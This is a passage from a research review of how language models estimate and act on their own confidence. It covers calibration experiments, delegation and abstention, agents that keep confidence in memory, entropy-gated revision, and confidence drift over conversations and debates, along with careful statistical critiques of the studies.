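A model could pass on the questions it would get wrong because they look hard, without using any signal of its own confidence. Ackerman therefore controlled for topic, question length, the share of characters that aren't letters and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

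After these controls, the correlation between getting a question right in the baseline test and choosing to answer it in the game was at most 0.3, which accounts for 9% of the remaining variation. For many combinations of model and question set, it was not clearly above zero. The correlation between delegating and baseline entropy over the answer options reached nearly 0.5 in the best model, or nearly 25% of the remaining variation. The correlation with entropy is the fairer test of whether a model uses its confidence, because a model whose confidence is a poor guide to correctness will show a weak correlation between correctness and choosing to answer even if it follows its confidence perfectly.

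The models also misread surface cues. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at such questions. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored higher with the teammate than the stronger of the two would have scored alone, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

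Part of the problem is the confidence threshold models use for answering. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, found that Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too little. The same general pattern appeared in a version without a teammate, where the model could only answer or pass, so misjudging the teammate can't be the main cause. The models' confidence may also have changed with the context, since nearly 30% of the answers they chose to give in the game differed from those in the baseline test. Such a change would weaken the measured correlation even in a model that followed its current confidence closely.

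Ackerman can't rule out that an unmeasured cue explains the remaining correlation. The steering experiment is stronger on this point because it changed the model's state while keeping the question the same. But the game covers many more models, and its prompt doesn't push them towards caution as the abstention prompt did.

### When confidence and decisions come apart

Some studies have found a weaker link between models' estimates of their own accuracy and their behavior. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) describes external software that asks a model for its confidence before and after it solves a problem, then uses the responses to decide whether to trust the answer, retry, stop or combine several attempts. This improved results on science, coding and image-based problems without any retraining. The paper concludes that models may have useful information about their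 own accuracy but need outside control to act on it. The improvement is better evidence that models have this information than that they need outside control, because software can use a signal more effectively than a model that already uses it to some extent. Extra attempts can also improve results by themselves.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined whether models follow misleading documents. On questions where the models were less certain, they were more likely to follow the document when they stated lower confidence, as expected if confidence guided the decision. But when Claude was told under one prompt to rely on its own knowledge, it often followed the document anyway and stated high confidence. These opposite patterns cancelled out when pooled over all prompts. An average over several prompts can therefore hide a strong link between confidence and behaviour,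 and a link found with one prompt may reverse with another.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, report no significant evidence, in any domain they tested, that models can state self-knowledge specific to themselves. Mathematics was an apparent exception, which arose because reasoning models tried to solve the problem before answering questions about their confidence. The result fits the weak AUROCs that Kumaran and colleagues found for verbalized confidence. It is also compatible with Kumaran and colleagues' finding about abstention, because a model can act in line with a confidence estimate that only weakly predicts its accuracy.

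*Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models often fail to take in external feedback. It reports ruling out model confidence as a cause, meaning that the failures were not explained by models holding on to the answers they are most confident in. It also ruled out familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning, and it offers no definitive explanation.

Even a clear correlation between high confidence and resistance to correction would not show that confidence causes the resistance. A model might have seen the same wrong answer many times in training, which could make it both confident and hard to correct. In that case, lowering its confidence would not make it easier to correct. Steering the model's confidence, as Kumaran and colleagues did for abstention, would test this.

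### Can a model read and change its own activations?

An estimate from a probe could also go wrong if the model saw the probe's score and could change the activations that the probe reads, because the score might then move while the answer stayed the same. Researchers have studied this ability with neurofeedback, a method from brain research in which people see a live score of their brain activity and learn to change it. The scores in these experiments measure properties such as the sentiment or morality of a sentence, not confidence.

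Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, gave models up to 256 sentences about moral or immoral behaviour. Each sentence was labelled 0 or 1 according to the model's own activations along a chosen direction. The model then predicted the label of a new sentence or wrote a sentence that would get a given label. It did better with more examples, and did best when the direction was the one that separated moral from immoral sentences. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor and control a small part of their internal activity.

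The labels come from the activations, but the activations depend on the text. A model that notices that kind sentences get a 1 can predict the next label, or write another kind sentence, without any access to its activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested this explanation in two ways. For directions found without the moral labels, simple classifiers that saw only the input words predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. The second test replaced the moral direction with an arbitrary one, unrelated to morality, by shuffling the moral labels before training the probe. A model that could read its activations might still have predicted the labels this new direction produced, but accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

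This failure removes the main reason for believing in the monitoring ability, since the successful predictions didn't require it. It doesn't prove that models have no access, because Li and colleagues had already found that models do worse on directions along which their activations vary little, and an arbitrary direction may be one of these.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested control by telling four models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and maximize a score. The score came from a probe for sentiment, morality or truth, and the models weren't told what it measured. Half of the comparisons rewarded...

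## Experiments that hand the estimate back to the model

Testing whether a written estimate changes what a model does requires putting the estimate where the model will read it. Two 2026 studies of agents did this, unlike the abstention experiments. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* keeps an agent's confidence in its context at every step, and Matsnev repeats the design with a closer baseline and more models.

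### Keeping confidence in an agent's memory

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* relies mainly on two simulated environments, with 140 tasks from each. ALFWorld is a household described in text, where the agent gets a goal such as putting a clean apple in the fridge and issues commands until it succeeds or reaches 50 steps. WebShop is an imitation online store, where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description.

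An agent's context ordinarily contains its past observations, thoughts and actions. Uncertainty-Aware Memory (UAM) adds a confidence between 0 and 1 and a short explanation of the agent's doubts, both written after the agent chooses each action. For example, an agent that has to examine a bowl under a desk lamp finds the bowl on a desk, writes 0.65 and notes that it can't see a lamp, which may be in a closed container. It reads this note when it chooses its next action. The memory can work only through the effect of this earlier text on the model's next tokens, because no software enforces caution.

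The table shows the ALFWorld results for memory, a separate reflection step, and the two together. The last three columns compare the confidence stated at a run's final step with whether the run succeeded.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Success | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 89 of 140 | 63.6% | 0.306 | 0.258 | 0.913 |
| Memory only | 92 of 140 | 65.7% | 0.109 | 0.220 | 0.963 |
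| Reflection only | 102 of 140 | 72.9% | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.958 |
| Both | 104 of 140 | 74.3% | 0.174 | 0.218 | 0.968 |

Memory alone cut ECE by almost two thirds, but the agent solved only three more tasks, which could easily be chance. Results on WebShop were similar, with ECE falling from 0.335 to 0.185 and the agent solving 44 tasks instead of 41. Memory therefore changed the agent's confidence much more clearly than its success rate.

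The Brier score improved less than ECE. Predicting a 65.7% chance of success for every run would score 0.225, and the agent with memory scored 0.220. Yet its AUROC was excellent, which suggests that the confidences were in the right order but close together. The high AUROC is less impressive because failed runs often end at the 50-step limit, and by then the agent has evidence that it hasn't finished the task.

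It is unclear how the baseline's confidence was measured. The baseline prompt printed in the paper asks for reasoning and an action but not confidence, yet the paper reports the baseline's ECE and, for one run, its confidence at every step. Matsnev describes the same paper's baseline as one that states its confidence but doesn't retain it. The comparison is fair if the ALFWorld baseline worked that way, but if the confidence came from a separate question, some of the drop in ECE could be due to the wording. Wording alone probably wouldn't account for a drop of 0.20, though, since rewording the request had a much smaller effect in Meyer and colleagues' trivia experiments.

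Even a comparison with a perfect baseline wouldn't show that the number matters, because the main version of UAM keeps both the number and the explanation. An explanation such as "I haven't found the lamp" is a useful reminder with or without the 0.65. The paper does include a template for a memory that keeps only the number.

### Reflection below a threshold

The reflection step is a gate like the ones in earlier sections, except that the model also reads the estimate. If the agent's confidence in a step is below a threshold, 0.85 by default, software holds the action back. It sends the agent a new prompt with the confidence, the explanation and the full context, and asks it to address the stated concerns. Three attempts run in parallel, and each can revise its proposal up to three times while its confidence stays below the threshold. The software then adds the confidences behind each action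 and carries out the one with the highest total. If two attempts propose searching a shelf, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, and the third proposes the desk with 0.95, the software chooses the shelf because its total is 1.5.

In one run of the bowl-and-lamp task, the baseline agent kept picking up the bowl, putting it down and re-examining the desk until it reached the step limit. Its confidence stayed between 0.65 and 0.95. The agent with memory and reflection noted that it didn't know where the lamp was, went to look elsewhere on its fourth action, and finished within ten actions.

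In tests with four thresholds and two lengths of history, reflection raised confidence in 91.5% to 99.5% of cases. Confidence tended to rise more in runs that went on to fail than in runs that succeeded, partly because successful runs usually started above 0.9 and had little room to rise. The paper also describes cases of "delusional confirmation", in which the agent replaces a doubtful plan with a wrong one and rates the new plan highly.

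The stopping rule could raise confidence even if the agent learned nothing. Imagine an agent that always proposes the same action and rates it 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 at random. Ratings of 0.7 and 0.8 trigger reflection, so the average before reflection is 0.75. The agent then re-rates the action up to three times and stops if it reaches 0.9, which happens in 19 cases out of 27. The average final rating is

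19/27 × 0.90 + 8/27 × 0.75 = 0.856.

The imaginary agent's confidence rises by more than 10 points with no change in the action. The real agent's average confidence rose by a similar amount, from 0.750 to 0.871, at the default threshold with a five-step history. But the imaginary agent's rating goes up only 78% of the time, compared with 98.8% for the real agent, so this kind of random re-rating can't fully explain the real agent's increase.

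The full system's effect on success is much clearer than that of memory alone. On ALFWorld, the baseline and the full system both solved 84 tasks and both failed 31. Only the full system solved another 20, and only the baseline solved the remaining 5. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur about 0.4% of the time.

The paper reports that the system corrected 14.3% of the baseline's failures and spoiled 3.6% of its successes, but these are percentages of all 140 tasks. The system corrected 20 of the 51 failures (39%) and spoiled 5 of the 89 successes (about 6%). In one spoiled task, the agent had correctly identified a pen, but its confidence fell slightly below the threshold. Its reflection raised the possibility that the pen was a pencil, and the agent then searched a drawer and ran out of steps. The low estimate was self-fulfilling in that run, whereas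 low estimates led to success in the corrected runs.

Most of the improvement came from reflection. With memory added, the agent solved two more tasks on ALFWorld and six more on WebShop. Reflection also uses extra computation, and an agent that took a majority vote over six samples at every step, with no confidence gate, reached 69.5% on ALFWorld, within five points of the full system.

### The same comparison on five models

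Matsnev isolated the memory more carefully by comparing two agents that follow the same instructions, only one of which keeps its confidence and explanations in the context, as in UAM. Matsnev tested both agents with five models on five benchmarks, using 100 tasks per benchmark and one run per task. The benchmarks were ALFWorld, WebShop, REAL (a set of simulated websites), and versions of ALFWorld and WebShop in which half of the requests omitted important details.

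Average success was 28.6% when the agent discarded its confidence and 27.8% when it kept it. If we treat the roughly 2,500 runs of each design as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference of −0.8 points runs from about −3.0 to 1.4. A large average benefit from keeping the confidence is therefore unlikely, at least for these models and tasks. On ordinary ALFWorld, where *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* found a small gain, success fell for four of the five models and the average fell from 60.6% to 56.5%.

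An average near zero can hide real effects in opposite directions. Keeping the confidence raised GPT-5.1's success on ALFWorld from 57.5% to 68.5% and lowered GLM-4.7's from 83.1% to 70.9%. On REAL, GLM-4.7 solved no tasks without the memory and 22.4% with it. These differences vary more than sampling error alone would predict, so keeping the confidence may help some models and hurt others. But the 0% on REAL may also reflect a technical problem, and Matsnev didn't repeat the runs.

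A third design, which also keeps an estimate of how incomplete the user's request is, had a success rate of 27.0%. Matsnev describes the decline from 28.6% to 27.8% to 27.0% as "capability dilution", meaning that each added uncertainty instruction takes reasoning away from the task. This can't explain the first drop, because the first two agents have the same instructions. Both drops are also smaller than their sampling error.

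Memory didn't eliminate overconfidence either. For GPT-5.1, stated confidence exceeded the success rate in every confidence group, with all three designs and on all five benchmarks. ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66.

### What a fall in ECE consists of

When a model is overconfident in every group, ECE has a simple form. Let group b contain n_b of the N runs, with average confidence conf_b and success rate acc_b. Every gap has the same sign, so the absolute values make no difference:

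ECE = Σ (n_b/N)(conf_b − acc_b) = mean confidence − success rate.

ECE can therefore fall because confidence dropped, success rose, or both. We can recover mean confidence by adding the success rate to ECE. The next table shows this calculation for four of Matsnev's models on WebShop, using confidence at the last step. In each cell, the first figure is for the agent that discards its confidence and the second for the agent that keeps it.

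| Model | ECE | Success | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.484 → 0.256 | 31.9% → 41.8% | 80.3% → 67.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.451 → 0.583 | 23.0% → 8.1% | 68.1% → 66.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.459 → 0.448 | 23.0% → 17.8% | 68.9% → 62.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.523 → 0.562 | 15.0% → 18.0% | 67.3% → 74.2% |

GPT-5.1's ECE fell by about 23 points, with roughly 13 coming from lower confidence and 10 from higher success. Taken at face value, these results mean the memory caused both changes.

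But 100 tasks are too few to establish the second change. The difference in success has a standard error of

√(0.319 × 0.681/100 + 0.418 × 0.582/100) ≈ 0.068,

so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +23 points. (The true interval is slightly wider, because success rates such as 31.9% aren't possible with exactly 100 scored runs.) To detect a real difference of this size four times out of five, Matsnev would have needed about 370 runs per design. Comparing the two agents task by task could be more precise, but the overall success rates don't show on how many tasks they disagreed.

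The fall in confidence is better established. The standard error of the difference would be about 6 points even if every rating had been either 0 or 1, the largest possible spread. Real ratings vary less, so the 13-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

DeepSeek's ECE rose by 13 points for a different reason. Its confidence barely changed, but its success rate fell by 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −25 to −5. This is stronger evidence than GPT-5.1's gain, but with two dozen such comparisons, one could look this strong by chance. For Qwen3.5-35B, success and confidence both rose, but confidence rose more, so ECE got worse. The memory would look like a failure by ECE alone, even though the agent solved slightly more tasks with it.

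The same arithmetic applies to *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* if its agents were also overconfident in every group. The baseline's mean final confidence on ALFWorld would then be 94%. Memory alone would lower it to 77%, and adding reflection would raise it to 92%. This would explain why the full system solves more tasks than the agent with memory alone but has a higher ECE, since reflection raised the success rate by about 9 points but would have raised confidence by about 15.

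### Returning token entropy as a report

Keeping a model's stated confidence in its context gives the model back its own words. Token entropy, by contrast, is calculated from probabilities that aren't normally in the context. *Entropy-Guided Loop* (Correa and de Matos, 2025) turns these probabilities into a report that the model can take as input.

The model first answers as usual while software records the probabilities of the leading candidates for each token. The software then checks three quantities: the highest entropy at any token, the number of low-confidence tokens, and perplexity, a measure of how improbable the answer's tokens were on average. If any of these exceeds its limit, the model gets one chance to revise. The revision prompt lists the uncertain tokens with their probabilities, the alternatives and the surrounding text. For a wrong date, the prompt might show that "1912"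 had a probability of 0.45 and "1921" had 0.40, which shows the model where it was uncertain and by how much.

Correa and de Matos report that the loop revised about 31% of responses and raised accuracy by 16 percentage points. The other 69% stayed the same, so the whole gain must come from the revised responses. If both figures describe the same test, at least 16/31, or 52%, of the revised responses must have changed from wrong to right, and more if the loop also made some right answers wrong. In that case, the trigger must have selected mostly wrong answers, and the model must have corrected many of them.

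These figures can't separate the effect of the report from the effect of a second attempt. A model asked to check a difficult answer may find the mistake without seeing any probabilities. To test this, the model could revise the same 31% of responses once with no report and once with a report that highlights tokens it was sure of. If the real report led to better revisions than both, its contents would be responsible for the difference.

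In *AdaNav* (2025), an agent follows verbal directions through a space using camera images, and a small trained module decides how the agent should reason at each point. The module receives the current observation and the entropy of the agent's past and present action choices. Entropy that stayed high throughout a run was associated with failure, while brief spikes were also common in successful runs. A history of estimates can therefore contain information that the latest estimate lacks, which is the main argument for keeping them in memory. But *AdaNav* trains its module to use this history, whereas a language model with UAM gets no such training.

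### Stopping rules and entropy gates

Other systems respond to entropy without showing it to the model. *Partial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) lets the model write until one token's entropy, calculated over the 50 most likely tokens, reaches a threshold. It then cuts the reasoning off and searches for a better continuation by adjusting the model's internal representations. Each line of reasoning can be cut off only once, and only after a minimum number of tokens, which prevents an uncertain opening word from ending it immediately.

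*Entropy-Gated Latent Recursion* lets the model keep writing but reruns its top layers up to three times at the most uncertain 5% of tokens. With the best number of repeated layers, this raised a small model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 64.6% to 65.0%, a difference of two problems. The researchers chose the number of layers from the test results, so even this gain may be too optimistic. Repeating ten layers lowered accuracy to 61.6%.

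A majority vote over ten versions, each repeating a different number of layers, reached 69.2%, but a vote over ten ordinary random samples from the same model, with no gate, reached 72.6%. Most of the improvement on this test therefore came from voting among varied answers. Comparing the gate with one that fires on a random 5% of tokens could show whether entropy picks useful places to intervene.

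In code repair, an estimate can determine when the system stops trying. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Execution-Guided Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a loop that ends when a patch passes all tests, when it reaches a maximum number of rounds, or when the patch's quality stops improving. Quality is a weighted sum of whether the patch can be applied, the share of tests it passes, and a confidence score equal to e^(−H), where H is the average token entropy. Suppose a rewritten patch passes the same eight of ten tests, but its average entropy falls from 0.5 to 0.1 nats, which raises its confidence score from 0.61 to 0.90. Its quality score rises too, so the loop continues even though the patch passes no more tests.

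The regeneration experiments of Rakasi and colleagues used only a probe's uncertainty score to decide which program to keep. Their loop stops when the score falls below a threshold, and after five failed attempts it returns the program with the lowest score. Regenerating helps only if the replacement that passes is more likely to be correct than the program it replaces. That was hard to achieve because the probe's scores correlated only weakly with correctness, at −0.20 to −0.48 on one of the two benchmarks.

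The loop reduced accuracy in five of six set-ups, but the losses are smaller than this count suggests. One benchmark had only 31 test problems, so a loss of 3.2 percentage points is one problem. Converting all the percentages back to problems gives the following:

| Model | HumanEval (31 problems) | BigCodeBench (155 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −3 | −5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | −1 | −6 |
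| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | −1 | +9 |

Overall, the uncertainty loop lost a net 7 problems in 558 attempts, or 1.3%. This is weak evidence that the loop does harm, but good evidence that it isn't worth the extra time, since it took 2.5 to 4.6 times as long as answering once. Regenerating until the code passed its tests gained 70 problems in the same set-ups, though that comparison is biased towards the tests.

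The probe's scores also become less well calibrated once the loop uses them to decide when to stop. Among first drafts, a low score might go with an 80% chance of being correct. By the fifth attempt, the same score can go with a lower chance, because repeating until the score is low favours programs that the probe wrongly scores low. An engineer therefore has to measure calibration again after the loop has run to know how reliable the delivered programs are.

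### A control that shows the model the wrong number

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* and Matsnev both compare an agent that reads its own past confidence scores with one that reads none. Any difference in behavior could come from the information in the scores or from their mere presence, which might make the text resemble careful work or remind the model to check. An experimenter can separate these two causes by showing the agent a number that carries no information about the current run.

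Matsnev did something similar when scoring the runs. One common method predicts whether an agent's run succeeded from the geometric mean of its step-by-step confidences. For GPT-5.1 on ALFWorld, this gave AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96. When Matsnev replaced every confidence with a random number between 0 and 1, the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.94. Failed runs are longer, and the geometric mean of such random numbers tends to fall as more are included, so the method was largely measuring run length. Matsnev used the random numbers only for scoring and never showed them to an agent.

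An experiment that makes the same substitution inside the agent's context would need two more conditions. In one, the agent reads shuffled confidences, taken from the same steps of other runs, which have the usual range and trend over time but no connection to the agent's situation. In the other, it reads the same value, say 0.80, at every step. The table shows two invented sets of success rates that such an experiment might produce.

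| Confidence in the agent's context | The information helps | Any number helps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| Its own | 66% | 66% |
| Shuffled | 60% | 66% |
| Always 0.80 | 60% | 66% |

The existing experiments provide only the first two rows, and comparing those gives the same six-point gain in both cases. Shuffled numbers might also make the agent perform worse than it would with no number, for instance if a low value leads it to abandon a good plan. This would show that the model responds to the number's content, but a comparison with shuffled numbers would then exaggerate the benefit of the true one. The constant value helps reveal this exaggeration because it doesn't raise false alarms at particular steps.

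The experimenter should leave out the written explanations, since a shuffled explanation might mention a missing lamp in a task without lamps. Actions and observations have to stay in all four conditions, because carrying answers forward can make confidence drift even without the numbers. The agent will also still have the internal signals that influence abstention. Its own written number probably matches those signals, while a shuffled number doesn't, so the experimenter can measure the effect of the text separately.

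Shuffling would also yield a response curve. Because each agent reads randomly assigned numbers, the experimenter can group runs by the average confidence shown and compare success rates to see whether the estimate is self-fulfilling or self-defeating.

The control matters for calibration too. Suppose an agent with a success rate of 65.7% finds 0.77 written at every earlier step and copies it at the end. Its ECE would be 0.77 − 0.657, or about 0.11, close to the 0.109 of the agent with memory on ALFWorld. The real agent can't have been copying one fixed value, because that would give an AUROC of 0.5 and its AUROC was 0.963. But the baseline without this memory already had an AUROC of 0.913, so the memory may have done little more than lower confidence overall, and numbers from other runs might do this just as well.

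An experiment on confidence would need fairly few runs. If confidence ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2, about 250 runs per condition are enough to detect a five-point change in average confidence four times out of five. Detecting a five-point change in a success rate near 65% with the same reliability takes about 1,400 runs per condition, ten times as many as *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* used for each agent on ALFWorld.

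## Experiments on confidence over repeated rounds

A model's earlier output can affect its later confidence even without a score in its context. In an ordinary conversation, the model's input includes its previous answers each time it writes a new one. If its confidence then changes, the cause might be those answers, the user's latest message or chance. To separate these causes, an experiment needs a comparison without the earlier answers.

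### Asking a model to elaborate

*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 under three conditions. In the baseline condition, a model answered each question once. In the self-anchoring condition, it answered and then responded to four follow-ups, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?", with the whole conversation in its context. In the repetition condition, it answered each question five times, in a fresh conversation each time. Harshavardhan prepared 150 questions but used only 15 per model in the self-anchoring condition: five factual, five technical and five open-ended.

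Between the first and fifth turns, Claude's average confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 6.0). GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 points and Gemini's by 0.1, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. Nearly all of Claude's fall came from the five open-ended questions, where its confidence dropped by 9.4 points. On the factual and technical questions, all three models were close to 100% confident throughout.

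Claude's confidence changed by only 0.4 points over the fresh conversations, which suggests that something in the long conversation lowered it. But the evidence is weak. Even if no model's confidence drifted, at least one of three tests would give a result this strong about 8% of the time. One of the follow-ups also asked what the model was most and least confident about, which could lead the model to express doubt. According to the paper, the confidence figures came from this follow-up, but it was asked only once per question, and measuring a change takes two figures.

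The calibration results have a more serious problem, which shows up in the ECE at each turn.

| Model and condition | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | 0.352 | 0.115 | 0.344 | 0.076 | 0.320 |
| Claude, fresh conversations | 0.292 | 0.055 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Gemini, same conversation | 0.331 | 0.199 | 0.332 | 0.066 | 0.333 |
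| Gemini, fresh conversations | 0.327 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.2, same conversation | 0.355 | 0.196 | 0.484 | 0.059 | 0.629 |
| GPT-5.2, fresh conversations | 0.354 | 0.123 | 0.077 | 0.084 | 0.144 |

Harshavardhan interprets the fall in the fresh conversations as a natural improvement that self-anchoring prevents. But a fresh conversation contains nothing from the previous ones, so the second repetition is the same experiment as the first, and Gemini can't have learned to be calibrated in between.

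A change in the scoring would explain the numbers better. The open-ended questions have no single correct answer, and Claude's answers to them scored near zero for accuracy. If Gemini's did too, at 98% confidence, and its other ten answers were correct with confidence near 100%, its ECE would be about 0.98/3, or 0.33, as in the first repetition. If the scoring then excluded the open-ended questions or counted Gemini's answers to them as correct, its ECE would drop almost to zero, as in the second.

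Scoring probably also explains why GPT-5.2's ECE rose to 0.629. Its confidence rose by less than one point, so nearly all of the increase must come from more replies being marked wrong. A grader could mark a reply wrong if it only adds details or lists reasons without repeating the answer. In all three models, ECE falls at the second and fourth turns and rises again at the third and fifth, which gradual drift wouldn't produce.

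### Showing or hiding the first answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of a single visible answer in a much larger experiment. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. A second prompt then asked for a final answer, and either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also described another language model, which agreed, disagreed or gave no opinion, and stated how accurate that model was. This other model was fictional, so the researchers could choose its opinion and accuracy.

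The researchers measured confidence as the token probability of the option the model had first chosen, rescaled to be roughly calibrated. They compared it with the value Bayes' rule would give based on the model's initial confidence. When the first answer was hidden and the adviser gave no opinion, final confidence was only 0.1 points too high. Showing the first answer made it 21 points too high, even though that answer contained no new evidence, because the same model had produced it from the same question.

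Showing Gemma its answer also made it less likely to change that answer. Across all types of advice, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the adviser gave no opinion, Gemma never changed it.

Simple copying doesn't explain this effect. In a task where the model had to pick the even number out of two, Kumaran and colleagues sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but its own answer only 8.8% of the time. The effect also doesn't depend on text in the prompt outweighing knowledge from training, because it remained when the prompt supplied all the facts needed, in the form of latitudes for 400 invented cities. It does depend on the model treating the visible answer as its own. When the prompt attributed that answer to another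 model, the effect vanished, and Gemma changed the answer about equally often whether it was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%).

Disagreement had the opposite effect. Suppose the model is 75% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of

0.75 × 0.3 / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56.

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma reacted to disagreement on average 2.58 times as strongly as it should have. In this example, that would lower its confidence to about 0.27 and make it switch answers. Its reaction to agreement was only about 10% too strong.

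After disagreement, Gemma's confidence was 30 points too low when its first answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible. Seeing its answer overcorrected for the low confidence but still made Gemma's estimate more accurate in this case. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less when they could see them.

### Revising an answer over several rounds

In the latitude experiment, the model could revise its answer once. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had two small models repeatedly criticize and revise their answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The models were Llama-2-7B-Chat and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Huang and colleagues tried three procedures: plain prompting, prompting with written step-by-step reasoning, and fine-tuning on examples of self-correction.

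The reported expected calibration error (ECE) kept rising over the rounds. By the fifth round, high-confidence answers were right less often than in the first. Plain prompting gave Llama-2 its highest ECE, and written reasoning tended to lower it. Fine-tuning improved calibration in Llama-2 but worsened it in the DeepSeek-trained model.

Llama-2's accuracy fell over the rounds of plain prompting, so its rising ECE doesn't establish that its confidence rose. The DeepSeek-trained model gives better evidence of growing overconfidence, because its calibration got worse even though its accuracy recovered after an early dip. But the experiment had no condition in which either model revised its answers without seeing the earlier ones, so the results don't establish that rereading them caused the change.

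Both models were also very poorly calibrated. Llama-2's ECE stayed below 0.7, and the other model's was higher. Overconfidence can produce an ECE of 0.7 only if at least 70% of the answers are wrong, which is close to the 75% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. So we can't assume that the results apply to stronger models.

Huang and colleagues also tested when to recalibrate. Rescaling the probabilities once, after the last revision, gave the lowest ECE. Rescaling before the first revision or after each one left ECE high, and in Llama-2 it was higher than with no rescaling. In the abstract, however, they name rescaling after each revision as the best method. A correction made before the revisions works poorly afterwards because it is based on answers the model has since replaced.

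### Bets during a debate

Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' stated chances of winning should average 50%, and a higher average shows overconfidence without a grader. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates in each of four set-ups, using ten models. Each side gave three speeches and, after each one, stated its probability of winning as a bet from 0 to 100.

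| Set-up | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| Two copies, told they each had a 50% chance | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Two copies, bets shown to both sides | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 |

Confidence rose in every set-up, even though both sides couldn't have become more likely to win. Telling the models their true chance of winning removed the initial overconfidence and some of the increase. Part of the remaining 7-point rise may have come from correcting bets that were too low, since Gemini 2.0 Flash opened at 36% in this set-up. A rise to 50% by that model alone would have raised the overall average by 1.4 points.

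Confidence rose by 10.7 points when both sides could see the bets and by 11.1 when the bets were private, so the increase doesn't seem to depend on the debaters reading each other's numbers. The speeches are a more likely cause, but Prasad and Nguyen had no condition in which a model bet without rereading its own speeches. Each model bet before it saw the opponent's speech for that round, so it had always read one more speech from its own side. This could make a debater too confident, but it doesn't easily explain the increase, because the share of speeches from its own side fell from 100% to 60% over the debate.

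Three bets are too few to tell whether confidence would level off. The second increase was larger than the first for different models and for copies with private bets, but smaller in the other two set-ups.

### Irrelevant text and corrective feedback

A long conversation also gives a model more text to read, which alone can change its confidence. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Shift* by keeping the model's reasoning fixed. They took Qwen3-32B's written reasoning on 500 mathematics problems, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model rate its partial solution on a ten-step scale. They then repeated the rating with passages from Shakespeare's plays before the problem.

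With only the problem in the context, the model gave the top rating, "Almost certain", to 62.0% of the partial solutions. This share rose to 68.0% when 128 tokens of Shakespeare were added, and to 90.4% with about 16,000 tokens. On a scale from 0 to 99, the longer text had a smaller effect, raising the share of top scores from 85.9% to 90.4%. The problem and the reasoning stayed the same, so the extra text must have caused the increase.

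The same long text made the model less likely to check its work. When Rodionov and colleagues had it continue from nearly finished reasoning, it stopped within 64 tokens in 46% of cases with the text and 21% without it. With the text, it also wrote "wait", a common sign of a self-check, about half as often. In a related test with Qwen3.5-27B, 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare lowered accuracy on olympiad problems from 74.5% to 67.8%. Confidence and accuracy can therefore move in opposite directions, although these tests don't show that higher confidence caused the model to check less.

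If each turn of a conversation contains a useful clue, a model's confidence should rise. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a series of clues about a secret object or city. Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence didn't rise as the clues accumulated. Its rank correlation with the number of clues, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.06 for objects and −0.07 for cities. They also measured the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether the clues were sufficient to single out its answer. This probability did tend to rise with the number of clues, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.69. To check that such increases came from the clues, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of them with empty exchanges. The sufficiency question distinguished real clues from this filler better than stated confidence did.

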